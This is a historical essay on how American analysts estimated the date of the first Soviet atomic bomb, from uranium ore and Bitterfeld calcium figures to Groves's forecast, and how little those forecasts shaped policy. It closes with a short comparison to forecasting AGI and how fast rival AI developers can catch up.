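The order of calcium for 720 tons of uranium a year reflected planned capacity rather than actual output. Soviet-controlled mines produced only 338 tons of uranium in all of 1947, so no factory could have sustained that rate for long. But a government doesn't usually order that much calcium unless it expects to find the uranium, and by 1949 the mines were producing over 100 tons a month.

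In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts took the calcium as a sign that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They checked this against their ore figures, which gave the Soviet Union 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. By their later figures, two such reactors would need 200 tons to start and about 500 tons a year after that, so the uranium would run out in about five years. The analysts concluded in the report that the Soviet Union couldn't support a project of that size, though the ore figures could instead have been too low. They added that the programme was "not proceeding well".

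Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris". Steury suggests that scientists who were used to hard data may have been uneasy with reports from agents. That doesn't fit very well with how thoroughly they checked the calcium, or with the 1948 plan by British and American officers to have an agent at Bitterfeld contaminate it with a neutron-absorbing form of boron. The plan failed because distillation at the plant stopped for a year and the agent, afraid of getting caught, wouldn't put enough boron into the undistilled metal. So the analysts seem to have believed the reports about the calcium and rejected only the amount of uranium it implied.

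In mid-1949, the estimates based on calcium and on ore still differed. Bitterfeld had by then distilled 680 tons of calcium, enough for 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore figures, the analysts thought that the Soviet Union probably had 850 tons of uranium and possibly 1,320. The mines and the German stock had actually supplied around 2,000 tons, before losses in processing, so the calcium estimate was closer. The calcium was less reliable for estimating reactor power. The first reactor in the Urals had a power of only 100 megawatts, a fifth of the total that the analysts had inferred for two reactors.

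### Did the ore figures cause the wrong date?

A month after Joe-1, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant that estimates of Soviet ore had rested entirely on "geologic reasoning".

This is too simple, because even the low ore figures left enough uranium for a first bomb. The 514 tons of oxide in the June 1947 report contained more than 400 tons of uranium, over twice what the Moscow and Urals reactors needed to start. When geologists persuaded the CIA in 1948 that Soviet reserves were larger than it had supposed, Hillenkoetter revised his forecast of the number of bombs. He now expected the Soviet Union to have at most 20 by 1955 if it finished the first in 1953, or 50 if it did so in 1950. The supply of ore mattered more for the size of the stockpile than for the date of the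 first test. At most, the apparent shortage made it easier to believe that the whole project was struggling. The CIA had also heard that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority" was worried about the lack of progress.

The estimated date of the first Soviet bomb depended mainly on when the first Soviet reactor had started, which the analysts placed about six months too late. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had got no further than the Americans had in December 1942, when the first small American reactor started up. They added the two years and seven months that the Americans had then taken to test a bomb, and arrived at January 1950.

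Kurchatov's reactor had been running since Christmas Day 1946, and the Bitterfeld reports contained a clue to this. In November 1946 Soviet officials had sent the plant purity limits based on theory, and the following February they replaced them with more realistic ones. At the time, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues attributed the new limits to measurements on a small mock-up. Years later he realised that they came from experience with a working reactor. If he and his colleagues had counted from Christmas 1946, the same calculation would have given a date in early August 1949, three weeks before Joe-1.

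## What the forecast did to American policy

Gordin calls the question of when another country would get the bomb a crucial driver of American policy. It is hard to show that Groves's answer to that question drove policy. Officials certainly heard his forecast, and many seem to have believed something like it, but there is little evidence that they would have acted differently if he had predicted four years.

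### What officials heard

The Interim Committee had its own estimate months before Congress heard one from Groves. According to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*, the committee heard from the four industrialists on 1 June 1945 and concluded that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in plants for making bombs. Counting from that day, the range runs from June 1948 to June 1955, which includes both Joe-1 and the start-up of the large reactor in the Urals. Stimson's advisers therefore had a better forecast, though a wide one, than the 15 to 20 years the senators heard that November.

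The committee didn't treat this lead as a reason to wait. At its meeting the day before, most of those present wanted to protect the American monopoly for the time being, but they accepted that the secret wouldn't last long. On 6 June Stimson gave Truman the committee's advice, which was reasonable whether the lead was three years or ten. The members generally favoured international agreements to publish all nuclear research, backed by inspections. Without them, they wanted the United States to make as much fissile material as possible while it was ahead.

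Groves's advice to the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy was more urgent than his forecast implied. He thought there were at least five to seven years to settle the world's problems, but when McMahon suggested that acting would be easier before other nations had the bomb, Groves said he was "very much in favor of rapid action".

He believed the United States could stay ahead "for all time to come" if both sides followed the same rules, such as both keeping their work secret. If the Americans published everything and a rival published nothing, the rival would eventually discover something the Americans didn't know and overtake them. But he didn't think a lead gave much protection. Being a few steps ahead would do no good, he said, if the other country was close behind and had enough bombs. Even having ten times as many bombs as anyone else would not make the United States absolutely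 safe.

Groves also doubted that inspection could work. Inspectors would need to go everywhere, including into private houses, because scientists could do much of the theoretical work on a blackboard. A government might keep them out of a city by claiming that the roads were bad or there was smallpox, and the United States would then have to be ready to start a war. He expected inspection to become hopeless once atomic energy was in wide civilian use. But he didn't oppose inspection, and he supported the declaration that Truman had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers on 15 November, which proposed a United Nations commission to work out controls.

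The policy document that most clearly reflects Groves's forecast is a paper that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent to a committee of the State, War and Navy Departments in January 1946. After their planners consulted Groves, the Joint Chiefs wrote that a determined great power could make atomic explosives in five to seven years if it had foreign help with specialised machinery, and in 15 to 20 years if it didn't. They used Groves's numbers but changed the conditions slightly. When Groves gave the shorter estimate in the Senate, he assumed the country would have American designs and processes as well as foreign machines, while the Joint Chiefs assumed it would have only the information already available. They also left out his admission that he was guessing.

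The paper was guidance for the Americans who would work with the new United Nations commission. The Joint Chiefs wanted to withhold technical information until effective controls existed. They also wanted the United States to take all possible action before other countries had atomic weapons, because its pre-eminence would "wane with the passage of time". A page later they warned that "progress should not be hurried". These positions would be easy to defend whether the American lead was five years or 20. The paper is good evidence that Groves's numbers reached the people who wrote policy, but it does little to show that the numbers changed the policy.

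### What officials believed

In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, Johnson (1989) asked Arneson, the Interim Committee's former secretary, how much Americans had feared a secret atomic arms race in late 1945. Arneson said he didn't think they were "very much worried about anybody else having the bomb any time soon". They didn't believe the Russians were getting very far, he said, and the Germans and Japanese had turned out to have achieved little. He was speaking 44 years later and didn't say the view came from Groves, but he had worked closely with the officials who made atomic policy.

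The best-known evidence about Truman is shakier. Oppenheimer met him on 25 October 1945, and Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) recounts that Truman asked when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he didn't know, and Truman answered, "Never." The magazine cites *American Prometheus*, Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's 2005 biography of Oppenheimer. Truman did not record his conversations. In the two 1946 accounts the magazine quotes, he complained about Oppenheimer saying he had blood on his hands but didn't mention this exchange.

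If Truman did say "never", he probably didn't get it from Groves, whose longest known estimate up to then was 20 years. The remark also doesn't fit well with Truman's signing the declaration on international control three weeks later, since the declaration would have had little point if no other country could ever build a bomb.

Officials also had a reason to ignore Soviet claims of progress. As Gordin points out, the Soviet government had an interest in claiming a bomb early, to deter an American attack. On 6 November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", though the Soviet Union didn't yet have a bomb. Five weeks later ORE moved its earliest date for a Soviet bomb from 1950 to 1951.

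Policy may sometimes have shaped the forecasts, with some officials choosing the one that suited plans they already had. Gordin writes that the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, favoured a short estimate of the time the Soviets would need to build one. The Navy favoured a longer estimate, perhaps because it feared that the new weapon would make it obsolete.

### International control

Groves had several chances to press his views on international control. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes put him on a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary, to prepare an American proposal. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists memoranda he wrote to Byrnes, Acheson and the Joint Chiefs over the following months. He also advised Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the proposal to the United Nations that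 June. A photograph in Wellerstein (2012), *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, shows Groves sitting a few rows behind Baruch at a meeting of the United Nations commission that October. Baruch's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, had held the same job under Groves during the war and usually agreed with him.

But the forecast is hard to find in the proposal itself. Consultants drafted the proposal for Acheson's committee, and Arneson remembered Oppenheimer as their chief teacher. They wanted an international agency to own and run all the dangerous facilities, from the uranium mines onwards. Groves had said in the Senate that inspectors couldn't keep track of atomic plants in national hands once there were many of them, and international ownership dealt with that weakness. If he influenced the plan, it was more likely through his doubts about inspection than through his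 20-year forecast.

A long forecast could still have made American negotiators more stubborn, since people who expect to keep a monopoly for 20 years can hold out for better terms. Baruch did take a hard line, adding a demand that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. But Arneson, who served on the American delegation, thought the veto made no difference because the Soviet government would reject anything that opened its territory. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected the plan in July 1946 "as a whole and in its separate parts". Soviet secrecy is enough to explain the plan's failure, and Stalin was already building a bomb.

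In January of that year, Groves argued for a harsher policy in a memorandum on how atomic weapons would affect the future army. He wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The government didn't adopt this policy, which would have required knowing when a rival had started. Groves had just told the senators that he knew of no country making a determined effort to build a bomb.

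### Secrecy

Groves's forecast gave Congress a strong argument for secrecy because, by his two Senate estimates, withholding American help would delay a Soviet bomb by about a decade. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category called "Restricted Data" for information on the manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it.

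The government was already keeping atomic secrets before Groves testified. On 15 August 1945, Truman had ordered officials to prevent the release of information about the bomb without his approval. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill, and gave senators a much more immediate reason to tighten it than Groves's forecast did. The bill's sponsor, McMahon, had pressed Groves harder than any other senator on whether his estimate was a guess. People who expected a Soviet bomb soon could support strict secrecy as easily as people who expected one in 1965.

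The law also kept information from Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Groves and Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, both wanted this for reasons that didn't depend on a forecast about the Soviet Union. In November 1945 Groves had sent Arneson and a colleague to negotiate with the British, instructing them "don't give an inch, but be polite about it". Bush didn't want the United States to subsidise British industry after the war.

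### Bombs and war plans

American bomb production slowed sharply after the war. In his *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves expected to make three bombs in August, rising to seven in December. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over at the start of 1947, one of its members, Robert Bacher, visited Los Alamos and found no complete weapons. There were probably enough parts for seven, and Arneson recalled that the staff could have assembled them in a couple of weeks.

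Groves gave the senators reasons for the slower pace other than his forecast, though a government that expected Joe-1 in 1949 might have hurried more. The war was over, so a delay no longer led to more deaths, and he said "the pressure of time is gone". Scientists were going back to their universities because nobody could promise them a future on the project. He was closing the least efficient parts of Oak Ridge, which he thought might save 35 per cent of the money and lose 10 per cent of production. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that he still wanted to keep making bombs until there was a workable international policy.

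The Army Air Forces had asked for far more bombs than Groves could supply. In September 1945 their planners listed 66 Soviet cities and worked out how many bombs it would take to destroy them. They added 20 for enemy bases and battlefields, assumed only 48 per cent of bombs would reach their targets, and arrived at an ideal stockpile of 466. The minimum, which covered only the 15 most important cities, was 123. The planners didn't base either number on when the Soviet Union might have its own bombs.

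Groves replied on 26 September that the numbers were excessive. His letter is in the *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*. His reasons all concerned the weapon's effects. The planners had assumed that each bomb would destroy four square miles, and he thought they should at least double that figure. He also thought they didn't need to flatten a whole city to put it out of action. Two days later he gave the War Department an estimate of Soviet progress, but he hadn't used one in the letter to argue for a smaller stockpile.

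In October 1946 Tolman considered whether the United States should stop making atomic bombs to show good faith in the negotiations. According to Wellerstein, Tolman argued in a memorandum that the Soviet government would suspect secret production or a hidden stockpile, and that restarting production later would damage international relations. These arguments also don't depend on when the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

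The forecast, or a very similar one, mattered more in military planning. Army-Navy Journal's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) presented the War Department's thinking in April of that year. The planners expected any other country to take several years to complete one bomb, and several more to make a significant number. They concluded that only the United States would have atomic bombs in significant quantities for "perhaps as many as eight to fifteen" years, or until 1955 to 1962. They wrote that American strategy and tactics should evolve gradually in the meantime.

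The article doesn't name Groves as the source of the estimate. The planners never said how many bombs would be significant, so it's hard to say how wrong they were. They were also more cautious than the range suggests. They considered what would happen if the world agreed on international control and a country then broke the agreement, and decided that after about five years the United States had to be ready for atomic war at a year's notice.

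Someone at the Air Materiel Command in Ohio wrote a much less careful abstract of the article. It states that Russia was unlikely to have atomic weapons in quantity for eight to fifteen years, and that "therefore" nobody expected Russia to start a war in that period. This is the clearest case of a long forecast making someone feel safe. But it was an abstract for other officers, and there is no sign that anyone cut forces or delayed a weapon because of it.

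### After Joe-1

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Gordin writes that it surprised everyone, even the people whose forecasts had been roughly right. Shortly after Truman left office in January 1953, he told a reporter that he still wasn't convinced the Soviet Union had a working bomb, although it had by then tested three.

In October 1949, soon after the Soviet test, Truman approved an expansion of fissile material production that the Joint Chiefs had requested before the test. On 31 January 1950 he ordered work to go ahead on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses the fusion of light atoms. In the same decision, he called for a review of American strategy. The resulting paper, NSC-68, portrayed the Soviet Union as militant and expansionist and urged a large military build-up.

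Arneson, who was by then advising the State Department on atomic policy, recalled that he and his colleagues, including Secretary of State Acheson, all felt there "really wasn't any choice" about the hydrogen bomb. They thought the Soviet Union would certainly build it if the United States didn't. That argument would have been just as good in 1948, but it became urgent only after Joe-1. The long forecasts probably had their largest effect here. If officials had expected a test in 1949, they could have debated the hydrogen bomb over several years, instead of the four months between Truman's announcement of the Soviet test and his decision.

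Some changes in those months were not responses to the test. In the summer of 1949, American officials were close to a new agreement to share atomic information with Britain. Arneson said that the exposure of Klaus Fuchs as a spy in early 1950 ended the talks.

### The comparison with AI

Gordin wrote about these forecasts partly for people trying to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He thinks the Americans had a much easier question, because they were worried about one rival and one technology, and they already knew how that technology worked. People who forecast AGI don't agree on what would count as AGI. They also have to deal with secrecy, though now mostly companies keep the secrets.

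Groves was predicting how long a second country would take to build something that already existed, while most AGI forecasts are about when someone will first build AGI. His mistake is therefore more relevant to estimates of how quickly a rival company or country could catch up with the leading AI developer. Like Groves, people making those estimates can't see most of the rival's work and may not know what it has stolen.
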